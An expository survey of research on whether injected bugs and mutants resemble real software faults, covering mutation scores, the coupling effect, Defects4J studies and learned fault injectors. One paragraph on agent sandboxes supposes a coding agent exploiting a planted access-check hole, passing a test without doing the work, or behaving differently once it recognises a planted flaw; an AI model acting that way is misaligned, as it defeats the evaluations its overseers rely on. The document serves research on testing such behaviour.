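# Whether injected bugs and vulnerabilities resemble real faults

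## What it means for an injected fault to resemble a real one

Fault injection, or fault seeding, is the practice of deliberately putting defects into software. Researchers do it to measure how well tests, bug-finding tools, human reviewers and, more recently, AI agents handle defects. The results apply to ordinary software only if the injected defects resemble accidental ones in the respects that matter for the measurement.

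A fault is a defect in the code, such as a reversed comparison. A failure is the wrong result or crash that follows when the program runs and the fault takes effect. A fault can stay in a program for years without causing a failure if no input reaches the faulty line. A real fault is one that nobody intended, whether a person or a model wrote the code. An injected fault is one that somebody added on purpose, by hand, by a rule or with a model.

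Resemblance matters in an old use of injected faults, which is to estimate how many real faults a program contains. For example, someone plants 20 faults in a program, and testers who do not know where they are find 15 of them, along with 30 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found three quarters of both, so the program had about 40 real faults and about 10 remain. If the planted faults were easier to find, more than 10 real ones remain, but the testers cannot tell this from their counts. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls the assumption behind such estimates troubling and warns against putting much confidence in them.

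Real faults would be the better yardstick, but researchers usually cannot get enough of them, as Gay and Salahirad point out in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020), which covers one family of testing methods, counted more than 55 studies with artificial faults by the end of 2017 and only 12 with real ones. The records of real faults are also unreliable. In *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) cite earlier research which found that about 40% of the entries marked as bugs in issue trackers are really requests for improvements or other changes, and that the edits that repair true bugs are often mixed with unrelated ones.

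Researchers must then reproduce each real bug. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) collected 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs. Each bug needed a faulty and a repaired version that differ only in the repair, and at least one test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the repaired one. Someone who injects a fault already knows the faulty line, the input that triggers it and the correct code. Gay and Salahirad worked with 144 real faults from that database and were able to generate 32,002 artificial ones for comparison.

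A large set of injected faults is not necessarily a good one. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) replaced the ready-made faults for five programs from a standard repository with faults generated by rules, because test suites caught 60% of the ready-made faults on average, too many for a demanding comparison. For three other programs, including the Linux kernel, it used real faults from bug trackers.

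Developers may need to plant flaws for similar reasons in an agent sandbox, an isolated copy of a working environment in which they train or test an AI agent. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a coding agent will report, repair, ignore or exploit a hole in an access check, or a test that it could pass without doing the work. An untouched copy of a repository may contain no such flaw, or one that the developer does not know about, and then nobody can tell whether the agent overlooked a flaw or never came near one. If the flaw is planted, the developer knows where it is and can check whether the agent opened the file. The flaw needs to resemble a real one more closely here than in ordinary testing, because an agent that recognises a planted flaw may behave differently, whereas a test suite gives the same result whoever wrote the fault.

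### Mutants and the mutation score

Much of the evidence on injected faults comes from mutation testing, a method for grading a test suite, which is a collection of tests that each run the program on some input and check the result. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change. Such a copy is a mutant, and the rule behind the change, for example "replace less-than with less-than-or-equal", is a mutation operator. The tool then runs the suite on every mutant. If some test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original, the suite has detected, or killed, the mutant; otherwise the mutant survives. Some mutants survive every possible test because they compute exactly what the original computes. These are equivalent mutants, and Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, leave them out of the score:

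mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

No tool can identify every equivalent mutant, because whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable in general. People must judge the surviving mutants by hand or accept some error. Gay and Salahirad define the mutation score with all mutants in the denominator, so equivalent mutants lower a test suite's score.

Take a function that returns the highest of a list of temperatures:

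```
def highest(readings):
    best = readings[0]
    for r in readings:
        if r > best:
            best = r
    return best
```

The suite has two tests. Test 1 passes in the list [3, 7] and test 2 the list [7, 3]; both expect 7.

| Mutant | Change | Test 1 returns | Test 2 returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `r > best` becomes `r < best` | 3 | 3 | killed by both tests |
| B | `return best` becomes `return r` | 7 | 3 | killed by test 2 |
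| C | `best = readings[0]` becomes `best = 0` | 7 | 7 | survives |
| D | `r > best` becomes `r >= best` | 7 | 7 | equivalent |

Mutant D swaps the best value for an equal one whenever there is a tie. This makes no difference to the caller, so D is left out of the score. The suite kills two of the other three mutants, giving a score of 2/(4 − 1), or 67%. Mutant C survives because both tests use positive numbers. For [−2, −5], it returns 0 instead of −2. Adding that list as a third test raises the score to 100% and covers a case the suite's writer had forgotten.

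The corresponding exercise in *Fault-Based Testing* unexpectedly uncovered a real fault. The program under test converts line endings between operating systems, and one of the chapter's authors used it regularly and believed it correct. Seven tests killed one of four mutants, for a score of 25%, or 33% without the one equivalent mutant. An eighth test, a file with mixed line endings, should have killed a mutant that lacked one statement, but it did not because the original program failed on that file in the same way.

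Researchers now also use language models to write mutants, so they are no longer limited to a fixed list of operators. But a model's mutants may not compile, or may repeat the original program or one another, and *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) measures how often each happens. *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) changes the description of what the program should do, to produce a similar but different implementation. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) limits the model to changing exactly one line per mutant, a restriction whose justification is nearly fifty years old.

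### The two hypotheses behind mutation testing

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, proposed that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct". Under this competent programmer hypothesis, a faulty program differs from a correct one by a few small changes. Stein and colleagues note that the 1978 paper offered no proof of it. The companion idea, the coupling effect, is that test data that distinguishes a correct program from all programs with simple errors "is so sensitive that it also implicitly distinguishes more complex errors", in the words that Jia and Harman quote. The 1978 paper's abstract limits this claim to "many cases".

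Mutation testing uses small changes to a program to represent real faults. Some errors of reasoning alter only a little of the program's text, and small changes are a fair model of these. Others produce a large difference, and the method then depends on coupling, which means that tests that catch the small changes also catch the large one. *Fault-Based Testing* gives a reason to expect this. A complex change amounts to several small ones, and unless their effects mask each other, a test that reveals one of them may also reveal the complex change.

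Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, stated the argument precisely enough to check. Let f be the function that program P should compute, and let Φ be the set of programs close to P. The competent programmer hypothesis is that either P computes f or some program Q in Φ does. Suppose P gives the right answer on every input in the test data D, and every Q in Φ either computes the same function as P or disagrees with P on at least one input in D. Then, if the hypothesis holds, P is correct. If P were incorrect, some Q in Φ would compute f. That Q would agree with P on all of D, because P is right there, so it would have to compute the same function as P. P would then be correct, which is a contradiction.

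The set Φ is normally far too large to check in full. Coupling allows the tester to replace it with a small subset, μ, which contains the mutants, programs very close to P. The coupling effect holds when test data that distinguishes P from the members of μ also distinguishes it from the members of Φ. Under several assumptions, Budd and colleagues proved this for decision tables, simple programs that choose actions by looking up a combination of yes-or-no conditions. One assumption is that no two rules lead to the same set of actions. Without it the result can fail. They show two tables that agree on eight inputs, which are enough to eliminate every mutant of the first table, but disagree on another input.

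Nobody has such a proof for ordinary programs, so coupling has to be tested by experiment. Jia and Harman credit Jeff Offutt with distinguishing simple mutants, which have one change, from complex mutants, which have more than one. Researchers can therefore test whether suites that kill simple mutants also kill complex ones without using any real faults. Such a test doesn't show whether those suites catch real faults, which is the claim that matters in practice. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), a study at Google, treats mutants as suitable goals for testers only if they are coupled to real faults.

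The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write code that is close to being correct. Stein and colleagues describe a survey of more than 4,000 open-source projects that cast doubt on it by finding that most real bugs are far from the repaired code. They object that the survey required a single mutation to account for each bug. In their own study, they looked for chains of mutations that turn a repaired file back into the faulty one. Of several hundred faulty files, they rebuilt 14 exactly with the default operators of Pitest, a widely used Java tool, and 27 after adding five more operators. Many other chains got about halfway. By doubling the length of those chains, they estimated that 40% of the bugs lie within four mutations of correct code and 80% within twenty, provided that suitable operators exist. The missing operators would have to add new method calls or whole conditional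 blocks.

Twenty edits is a generous threshold for closeness, and doubling is a rough way to extrapolate. Still, the study separates the claim that programmers are nearly right most of the time from the claim that mutants resemble their mistakes. The first may well be true without the second, because the mistakes are small but of a different kind from mutants.

### Four senses of resemblance

Offutt and Hayes (1995) distinguished a syntactic view of faults, in which a fault is a difference in the text of the correct and faulty programs, from a semantic view, in which it is a difference in what the programs do. An injected fault can resemble a real one in either of these ways, and the uses of injected faults require considering two more.

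An injected fault resembles a real one in form when it changes a similar number of lines, makes a similar kind of edit and sits in a similar place in the program. One way to measure this is to check whether an injector could have produced the real fault. In the benchmarks that *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) examines, existing mutation operators could reproduce 20% of the faults. That figure depends as much on the injector as on the faults. It rises to 43% without two collections, one consisting of a type of fault that no operator covered and the other written for a library that the mutation tool did not support.

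Likeness of behaviour concerns which tests fail. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023) measures it for vulnerabilities, faults that an attacker can use to make a program do what it should not allow. Let V be the set of tests that fail on the vulnerable program and M the set that fail on the mutant. The Ochiai coefficient is

|V ∩ M| / √(|V| × |M|)

If three tests fail on each and two of these are the same, the value is 2/√9, or 0.67. In the study, a mutant mimics a vulnerability when the value is 1, which means that exactly the same tests fail. Gay and Salahirad's strongest grade of likeness also requires the tests to fail for the same reasons. They count the reason as the same even when the wrong outputs differ, as when a test expects 10, the real fault returns 12 and the mutant returns 7. Any such verdict also depends on the test suite. For example, the two tests above do not distinguish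 mutant C from the correct program.

Injected faults have likeness of conclusions if a researcher who used them would reach the same verdict as with real faults. Suppose one tool finds 60% of the injected faults and 30% of the real ones, and a rival finds 40% and 20%. A researcher using the injected faults would correctly choose the first tool but overestimate both tools' success by a factor of two. The injected faults would therefore be useful for choosing a tool but misleading for estimating how many bugs it will find. The same question arises when a model trained on injected bugs is used on real ones.

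The remaining sense of resemblance is whether a fault looks accidental. A discrimination test measures this by asking readers to sort injected faults from real ones and checking whether they do better than guessing. This makes no difference to a test suite, but it may matter most for a sandbox. Something outside the fault, such as a helpful comment beside it or an odd entry in the change history, could be enough to give it away.

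The temperature function shows how these come apart. Imagine that a programmer wants to discard sensor errors, forgets that temperatures fall below zero, and adds two lines at the top of the original function:

```
    readings = [r for r in readings if r >= 0]
    if not readings: return 0
```

This version returns the same result as mutant C on every list of numbers, but the mutant changes one value, whereas the programmer added two lines with an evident purpose. Mutant A resembles a real fault in its code but not in its behaviour. Reversing a comparison is a mistake people make, but here it causes the function to return the lowest reading and fail almost any test, so a fault like it would seldom reach finished software.

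Measurements on real faults show a similar gap. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023) examines the idea, common among builders of machine-learning injectors, that faults which look real are realistic. It reports that Pitest's plain operators produced faults that behaved like 65.11% of the real faults in a later version of Defects4J, compared with 9.76% for DeepMutation, a deep-learning injector. Machine learning itself does not explain DeepMutation's low share, since μBERT, which uses a language model, reached 61.39%.

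## How injected and real faults compare as code

A version history keeps each file as it was before and after a repair, so researchers can identify the fault from what the repair changed. If the fix inserted a check, the fault was a missing check. Most textual comparisons of injected and real faults use these before-and-after versions.

### The size and kind of edits in bug fixes

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Mutations*, set out to extend an earlier study of 296 errors in a single program, the typesetting system TeX. That study found that 21% of the errors involved one token, the smallest unit of code, such as a name, number or operator. Gopinath and his co-authors collected the histories of about 5,400 GitHub projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell. To separate repairs from other changes, they labelled 4,800 patches by hand and trained a text classifier on 4,000 of them. They then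 removed comments and formatting, compared successive versions of each file token by token, and divided every patch into chunks, which are unbroken runs of added, removed or replaced tokens.

Gopinath and colleagues measured a chunk's length as the average of the tokens removed and the tokens added. The traditional mutation operators all change a single token, such as `<` to `<=`, which gives a length of 1. The chunks in bug fixes had a mean length of 4.2 tokens in C and Java, 4.4 in Python and 4.5 in Haskell. Some long chunks raise these means, as about 60% or more of the chunks in every language had a length of three or less. But a fix often has several chunks. The shares they report imply that only 24% of the fixes in C and 31% of those in Java changed a single place, against 48% in Python and 53% in Haskell. A one-token mutant is therefore much smaller than a typical fix in C or Java.

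They also sorted the chunks by the mutation operator that could have produced them. They started from a published list of 77 operators for C and kept those that make sense in all four languages. The table combines some of their classes.

| Change found in bug fixes | C | Java | Python | Haskell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable replaced by another | 29.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 9.7% |
| Constant changed, or exchanged with a variable | 7.9% | 5.0% | 12.4% | 3.6% |
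| Value negated, or 1 added or subtracted | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| One binary operator replaced by another | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| No standard mutation operator | 61.8% | 62.4% | 62.2% | 86.5% |

About 38% of the chunks in the first three languages match a standard operator, and most of those are swapped variables. Without swapped variables, which not every tool produces, the share falls to between 4% and 13%. *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better* (2016), for example, presents the mutation of names and literal values as an extension of its method. Its operators match 14% more real faults but produce four times as many mutants. The share for binary operators is below 1% even among fixes with a single chunk. This is the most surprising row, because it should include the flipped comparison, the textbook example of a mutant. Some flipped comparisons are probably in the last row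 because the programmer changed something beside them in the same edit.

The chunks in bug fixes were about as long as those in other changes. The only statistically significant difference was 0.17 tokens, in Python. Bug fixes may look like any other edit, but the classifier may also have hidden a difference, since in a trial on 800 labelled patches it was right about only 73% of bug fixes and 81% of other patches. In the patches that the researchers had labelled by hand, the average change in a bug fix was larger, from 6.5 tokens in Java to 10.7 in Haskell. Among these patches, bug fixes were smaller than new features in C and Java, and larger in Python and Haskell. These figures make mutants look even less like real faults.

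Gopinath and colleagues accept that coupling could make up for this difference, but in 2014 they considered the evidence for it too weak.

### Which injected faults would survive testing

Engineers who build systems that must keep running, such as databases and flight software, inject faults into one component to see whether the rest of the system keeps working. They want to inject the kinds of faults that reach released software, so some of them studied records of real faults to identify those kinds.

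Durães and Madeira classified 668 faults from nine open-source C projects as missing, wrong or superfluous code. According to Gopinath and colleagues, 64% were missing code, 33% wrong code and 2.7% superfluous code. In *Definition of Software Fault Emulation Operators* (2003), Durães and Madeira turned the common classes into injection rules, such as removing a function call, or an `if` together with the statements it guards. Their injector, G-SWFIT, finds the machine instructions for such constructs in a compiled program and alters them, so it also works when the source code is unavailable.

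Gopinath and colleagues noticed that their data do not match these shares. They found replacements to be the most common change, with additions and removals about equally frequent. The two studies counted different things, which may explain much of the gap. Durães and Madeira classified each fault by what was wrong with the code, whereas Gopinath and colleagues counted chunks of changed code, which include incidental edits such as renamed variables. If Durães and Madeira's count is more accurate, deleting code is the most useful thing an injector can do, but it needs suitable code to delete. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* points out that a missing condition is easy to imitate in the repaired version of a program but hard in the faulty version, which already lacks the condition.

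Whether an injected fault could occur in released software depends on its location as well as the type of edit. Suppose an injector deletes a call that releases a lock on a database table. If the call was in the routine that handles every query, the next query would hang and the developers would notice within minutes. The same deletion could go unnoticed for years in the routine that cleans up when the disk is full. In *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, Natella (2011) therefore calls an injected fault representative if it reflects residual faults, meaning those that escape the development process.

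Researchers can check whether injected faults resemble residual faults, the ones that escape testing, by running a program's own tests on them. In *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*, Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2010) used G-SWFIT to inject more than 40,000 faults into a database system and ran a real test suite on them, for a total of 2 million runs. They concluded that 15% of the faults would not realistically have escaped testing. In *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, Natella and Cotroneo (2013) ran more than 3.8 million experiments on three systems. Up to 72% of the injected faults did not represent residual faults, because the regression tests, which developers rerun after each change, consistently caught them.

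The share of injected faults that nobody could have missed ranges from 15% to 72%, depending on the system, how thorough its tests are, and how many tests must fail before a fault counts as one of these. Natella computed the share at several cut-offs. All of the injected faults were of a realistic type, but many were in the wrong place. The studies show that rules taken from real faults can still produce many faults that would never have reached a user.

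Representative faults were spread unevenly over files and functions, so the 2013 study trained classifiers to find where a fault is likely to survive testing and to drop the faults injected elsewhere. In Natella's thesis, the inputs to these classifiers include a function's length and the number of other functions it calls. Passing the tests is only one condition for a fault to be representative. A reviewer or a static checker might have caught it, and today's test suite may contain tests written after an earlier bug in the same place.

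*Emulating representative software vulnerabilities using field data* builds on earlier findings that the types of edit used in fault injection could reproduce only a minority of vulnerabilities. It derives a separate set of edit types, called operators, for C code from public records of vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the OpenSSL encryption library and Xen, a program that runs virtual machines.

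### Injectors that copy past fixes

Stein and colleagues doubt that a general rule could supply the method calls that mutation operators lack, because such a rule couldn't sensibly choose which method a programmer might have called by mistake. They suggest learning operators from an application's earlier bugs.

Automatic program repair tools make some of the edits that mutation tools lack. They try small changes to a faulty program until its tests pass, and the same changes can break a correct program. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023) examined real faults that repair tools could match this way but two widely used mutation tools could not. The edits that matched these faults included swapping a call's arguments, omitting an argument, calling a similar method and deleting whole statements.

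The injector IBIR reverses the patterns that repair tools use to fix bugs, and it uses a bug report to decide where to apply them. *IBIR* (2020) measured how similar each injected fault was to the real fault in the report by comparing which tests failed on each. With 100 injected faults per report, the most similar one scored above 0.5 for more than half of the real faults, and plain mutation with the same number of faults did clearly worse. Many of IBIR's other faults had little in common with the real fault they targeted.

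Patra and Pradel's SemSeed, which they presented at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE (2021), learns its patterns directly from JavaScript repositories. It collects commits that change one line of one file and have a word such as "bug" or "fix" in the message. One of these fixes replaced `process.platform !== 'win32'` with `process.platform === 'darwin'`. SemSeed reverses the fix and puts placeholders in the place of names and literal values:

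```
correct:  id1.id2 === lit1
faulty:   id1.id2 !== lit2
```

Many expressions in another program will have the same shape as the first line, for example `item.errCode === -1` and `process.arch === 'x64'`. SemSeed chooses between them using embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from a large body of code. Names with similar uses get similar numbers. SemSeed compares each name or value at the new place with its counterpart in the original fix and averages the similarities. `item.errCode === -1` scores low because an error code has little to do with an operating system. `process.arch === 'x64'` scores high because `arch` and `'x64'` also describe the machine the program runs on.

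SemSeed now has to find a value for `lit2`, which does not occur in the correct code. It treats this as an analogy: which token is to `'x64'` as `'win32'` is to `'darwin'`? Writing e for the embedding of a token, it computes

e('x64') + e('win32') − e('darwin')

and does the same with the other names in the pattern. It averages the results and takes the token nearest to that average, from the tokens in the same file and the 1,000 most common ones in the fixes it learned from. Here the nearest token is `'x86'`, so the injected fault reads `process.arch !== 'x86'`. A tired programmer might well write that.

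Patra and Pradel gathered 3,600 bug fixes from 100 popular projects, learned patterns from the 2,880 oldest and checked whether SemSeed could recreate the bugs behind the 720 newest. It could not recreate 667 of them, 569 because their pattern did not occur among the older fixes and 98 because a token they needed was not among the candidates. It recreated 47 of the remaining 53 exactly. That is 6.5% of all 720, even though SemSeed could try ten different faults at each place and the test included only one-line bugs. Exact recreation is the test's only direct evidence that the injected faults look real, and it covers a small part of them. The others may still be realistic, because real bugs vary widely and a new one need not repeat an old one.

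Language models have made such pattern-learning less necessary. *SWE-Hub* (2026), a system that produces programming tasks for AI agents, has two ways of getting a model to write a bug. In one, the model receives working code and a menu of bug types, such as an off-by-one error, with instructions to be subtle and leave no comment revealing the bug. In the other, the system hides the body of a function and asks the model to rewrite it from scratch, which the designers expect will make it miss cases such as an empty list. Faults from the second method are closer to accidents than to injected faults because the model isn't instructed to make a mistake, even though the designers hope it will. *SWE-Hub* justifies both methods by claiming that rule-made bugs lack the nuance of real errors, but it doesn't measure this.

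### Whether faults that look alike behave alike

Ojdanic and colleagues tested whether injected faults whose code resembles a real fault also behave like it. They measured similarity of code with BLEU, a machine-translation score based on how many sequences of one to four tokens two texts share, and similarity of behaviour with the Ochiai coefficient, which is based on how many failing tests two faults share.

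In one real fault, a programmer had forgotten to check for a missing value before using it. A learned injector recreated the faulty method word for word, so its BLEU score was 1. Pitest kept the check but replaced its condition with `true`, which has the same effect as leaving the check out. Its version scored 0.48.

The experiment covered 592 real faults from 15 Java projects and about 2.6 million artificial ones, made by Pitest, IBIR, the language-model tool μBERT and the deep-learning tool DeepMutation. For each real fault, the researchers sorted the artificial faults into four groups by BLEU score, which measures how similar their text was to the real fault's. The most similar group contained an artificial fault with the same test results as the real one for 58.0% of the real faults. The figure was 55.2% for the least similar group, and 55.6% and 52.7% for the two groups in between. The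 results were similar when the researchers looked only at artificial faults in the method that the real fix had changed.

Location alone did not determine a mutant's behaviour either. Pairs of mutants from the same location had almost identical BLEU scores, but their Ochiai values varied widely.

This is good evidence against using BLEU to judge injected faults, but weaker evidence that similarity in code doesn't matter. BLEU averaged 0.955 for the group of faults that behaved most like the real one and 0.953 for the group that behaved least like it. Each artificial fault is a copy of a file with almost everything unchanged, so scores based on shared text differ little between faults. Two other measures of overlapping text gave similar results, but they have the same weakness. The researchers also excluded from the four groups all faults that shared no failing test with the real one, so the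 comparison could not have shown whether similar code makes such a complete miss less likely.

The measure of behaviour is also limited, because only 114 of the 592 real faults made more than one test fail. For the rest, an artificial fault counted as a perfect match if it made only that one test fail. Ojdanic and colleagues examined about 4,000 perfect matches by hand, and in 2.8% of them the test ended differently, with a crash in one version and a wrong result in the other. This low rate suggests that matched faults usually made the test fail in the same way, but a single test is little evidence of what a program does on other inputs.

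The comparison of tools suggests that past fixes are useful for making realistic faults. IBIR, which reverses repair patterns, matched the behaviour of 76% of the real faults, more than any other tool, partly because it made so many faults. With equal numbers, its lead over Pitest shrank to between 4 and 10 percentage points. DeepMutation also learned from fixes, about 787,000 of them, but matched under 10% of the real faults. The other three tools still matched 42% to 45% when limited to as few faults as DeepMutation made. Nearly half of DeepMutation's faults did not compile, and those that ran made ten more tests fail on average than the other tools' faults, because it tended to replace too much code at once. In one case it removed a whole check, where the researchers thought a programmer would more likely have got the condition slightly wrong.

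Learning from real fixes helped one tool but was not enough for the other. Anyone who needs injected faults to look and behave like real ones has to check appearance and behavior separately.

### What mined fixes leave out

All this work depends on collections of fixes, which have the same labelling problem as issue trackers. *SemLoc* (2026) needed real bugs to test a debugging method and began with a public set of 966,985 fixes, identified by the wording of their commit messages. Many of these turned out to change a requirement instead of repairing a fault. Patra and Pradel are more confident about the commits that SemSeed uses, and cite an earlier inspection in which 97% of commits chosen in a similar way were bug fixes. The two judgements may differ mainly in what they count as a bug. If a customer wants dates in another format, the programmer may well write "fix date format" in the commit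 message, even though the old code was correct when it was written. An injector that learns from this commit will produce code that doesn't meet the current requirement but doesn't imitate a mistake either.

*What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) describes Mutation Monkey, a Facebook injector that learned from changes already known to be faulty, including some that had caused outages at the company. The paper criticises an earlier method for assuming that any small change is a bug fix. Facebook's sample is stricter, but it is biased towards faults that do visible damage.

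Filtering fixes by size also biases the sample of real faults. SemSeed keeps only one-line fixes because a larger commit is more likely to mix a repair with unrelated edits. In the four languages that Gopinath and colleagues studied, between 47% and 76% of fixes changed more than one place, so such a filter discards a large share of real faults, especially the larger ones. The maintainers of Defects4J instead removed the unrelated edits by hand, which is slow and helps explain why the collection has hundreds of faults rather than hundreds of thousands.

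Cleaning a dataset of mined fixes cannot add faults that nobody has found. A fault that takes effect only on a rare input, or whose wrong results go unnoticed, leaves no fix to mine. Neither does a mistake that the programmer corrected before committing the code. The undiscovered faults matter more to anyone who wants to imitate what is still hidden in released software. Researchers' best option for imitating these is an indirect method like Natella's, which looks for places where the tests would miss a fault.

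## Whether tests that catch mutants also catch real faults

Before 2014, hardly anyone had checked whether test suites that detect more mutants also detect more real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues knew of only three earlier comparisons, all small, when they wrote *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014). In the first, Daran and Thévenod-Fosse (1996) studied a 1,000-line C program with 12 real faults. They ran only 1% of their mutants, and these caused wrong internal states and outputs similar to those from the real faults.

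*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) studied eight programs and found no practical difference between the share of mutants and the share of real faults that test suites detected. It concluded that mutants are a good substitute for real faults but that hand-written faults are not. All 38 of the real faults came from one program, Space, which has 5,905 lines of C. Namin and Kakarla (2011) repeated the work on Space with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between the mutation score and the detection of real faults. They found a much stronger correlation in five small Java classes, but graduate students had inserted those faults by hand.

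The two results for Space may both be right. Test suites could catch 70% of the mutants and 70% of the real faults on average, even if the suites that catch more mutants don't catch more real faults. Equal averages would be enough to estimate how many real faults a testing method finds, but using mutants to choose the better of two suites requires a correlation between catching mutants and catching real faults.

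Neither study accounted for coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. A suite that runs more of the program tends to catch more mutants and more real faults for that reason alone. Coverage also takes much less work to measure than a mutation score, so mutants are worth using only if they provide information that coverage does not.

### Pairs of suites that differ by one test

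Just and colleagues studied the 357 faults in Defects4J, which they selected from 1,179 changes marked as bug fixes in five Java programs. Developers who fix a bug usually add a test that would have caught it, or strengthen an existing one. The researchers used these tests to build pairs of test suites that differ by a single test. In each pair, one suite passes on the faulty program and the other fails because it includes the test that reveals the fault. Some faults had several revealing tests, so there were 480 pairs.

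The researchers then made about 230,000 mutants of the repaired programs, all in the classes (units of Java code, usually one file each) that the fixes had changed. They counted a real fault as coupled to a mutant if the suite with the revealing test detected the mutant and the other suite missed it.

For example, the real fault in the function that returns the highest temperature in a list is that it discards readings below zero. A developer fixes it and adds a test that checks that the list [−2, −5] returns −2. The table shows the results of the three tests on the real fault and the four earlier mutants.

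| Version | [3, 7] | [7, 3] | [−2, −5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault: discards readings below zero | passes | passes | fails |
| Mutant A: `r < best` | fails | fails | fails |
| Mutant B: `return r` | passes | fails | fails |
| Mutant C: `best = 0` | passes | passes | fails |
| Mutant D: `r >= best` | passes | passes | passes |

The first two tests detect two of the four mutants, A and B. Adding the third test lets the suite detect C as well, so the score rises from 50% to 75% and the real fault is coupled to C. The third test also fails on A and B, but the first two tests had already detected them. Just and colleagues left equivalent mutants such as D in the count because they are the same for both suites of a pair. Coverage does not change, since the first test already runs every statement in the function.

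Suppose the original suite had contained only the list [3, 7]. The new test would then detect both B and C for the first time, and the real fault would be coupled to both. But a developer could also have killed B by adding [7, 3], which passes on the real fault. The experiment shows that a test which reveals the fault also kills the mutant. A developer who writes tests against mutants relies on the converse, that a test which kills the mutant also reveals the fault.

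Just and colleagues found at least one coupled mutant for 262 of the 357 real faults, or 73%. Increased coverage explains part of this. In 222 of the 480 pairs, the revealing test ran statements that the other tests had not. It detected additional mutants in 94% of these pairs, with an average of 28. In the other 258 pairs, coverage stayed the same, and the revealing test detected additional mutants in 59%, with an average of two. The mutation score can therefore rise when a test suite improves but its coverage doesn't, though often because of only one to three mutants out of the several hundred made for each fault. Mutants that deleted a statement, or changed a comparison or a connective such as "and", were coupled more often than the others.

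In a second experiment, the researchers used three tools to generate 35,141 test suites and studied the 194 real faults that some of these suites detected and others missed. For each fault, they compared the mutation scores of suites that detected it with those of suites that missed it, counting only mutants in code that both ran. The suites that detected the fault scored significantly higher for 182 of the faults. To measure the size of the difference, the researchers estimated how often a suite that detects a fault scores higher than one that misses it, where 0.5 would mean no relation. The average ranged from 0.66 for the Closure compiler to 0.81 for the date library Joda-Time.

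All five programs had thorough test suites, and an automated test could reproduce every fault studied. The results may not apply to poorly tested software or to faults that appear only occasionally, such as those that depend on the order in which two processes run.

### Real faults without a coupled mutant

Just and colleagues examined the other 95 faults by hand. For 25 of them, an existing mutation operator was too weak. Twelve of these needed the deletion of a statement such as `return` or `break`, which the statement-deletion operator usually skips because the resulting code often does not compile. Seven more required a new operator. In four of these, the programmer had left out a call that processes a value before use, such as one that makes text safe to display on a web page.

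For the remaining 63 faults, the researchers saw no obvious operator that would help. In 37 of them, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to change or rewrite it. In seven, the program contained extra code, and the operators in this experiment could change or delete code but not add it.

Some of the 63 faults look very small. One program tested whether either of two integers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. But 65,536 times 65,536 overflows a 32-bit integer to exactly zero, so the check can succeed when neither number is zero. In another program, a table listed the wrong character for one accented letter. A standard mutant would replace the entry with an empty string, whereas only a test that looks up that letter reveals the real fault.

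In a charting library, a programmer introduced a fault by reading a value directly instead of calling a helper method that first checks whether the value exists. Other tests already killed every mutant in the helper method, so the test that revealed the fault killed no additional mutants.

Tests might also miss a complex fault because its parts cancel each other out, but this seems to be rare. *The Theory of Composite Faults* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce) estimated from 25 projects that more than 99% of the faults a test detects alone remain detectable by the same test when combined with another fault. The uncoupled faults more likely escape because no mutant reproduces any part of them.

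### Repetitions with newer tools and a finer scale

Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque (2022), in *Re-visiting the coupling between mutants and real faults*, repeated the experiment on a later version of Defects4J, with 337 real faults from 15 projects. They used two mutation tools, Major and Pitest, and found a coupled mutant for 80.7% of the faults. In most of these cases, both tools produced one. However, fewer than 4% of each operator's mutants were coupled.

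The faults without a coupled mutant usually had small fixes, and the tools had already mutated the affected code in most cases, so more mutants in the same places would not necessarily have helped. This differs somewhat from the 2014 study, where wrong algorithms were the largest group of uncoupled faults, but the findings are compatible because a wrong algorithm can have a short fix.

Gay and Salahirad asked how closely each mutant resembles the real fault in the tests that fail. They gave mutants the best possible chance by changing only the lines that the real fix had changed. Each mutant received a score from 0 to 10:

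- 0 if it did not compile, and 1 if no test detected it;
- 2 if only tests that do not reveal the real fault detected it;
- 3 to 9 if at least one revealing test failed, with higher scores for a closer match;
- 10 if exactly the revealing tests failed, for the same reasons as on the real fault.

Even on those lines, only 9.92% of the 32,002 mutants scored 10. About 21% did not compile, and no test detected another 18%. The median score was 2. Still, 74 of the 144 real faults (51%) had at least one mutant with a score of 10. This share is lower than in the other two studies mainly because the requirement is stricter.

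The results differ widely between the 31 operators. The table gives those that say most about which changes to prefer.

| What the operator does | Mutants | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces `+=` or a similar assignment with another | 18 | 10 | 8.83 |
| Inserts a logical operator, as in `true` to `!true` | 329 | 6 | 5.69 |
| Returns another variable or method result of a fitting type | 3,706 | 6 | 5.21 |
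| The same, but may also return constants found in the method | 18,679 | 3 | 3.97 |
| Replaces a comparison, or a whole condition with true or false | 1,116 | 4 | 4.65 |
| Inserts `++` or `--` | 1,160 | 2 | 3.81 |
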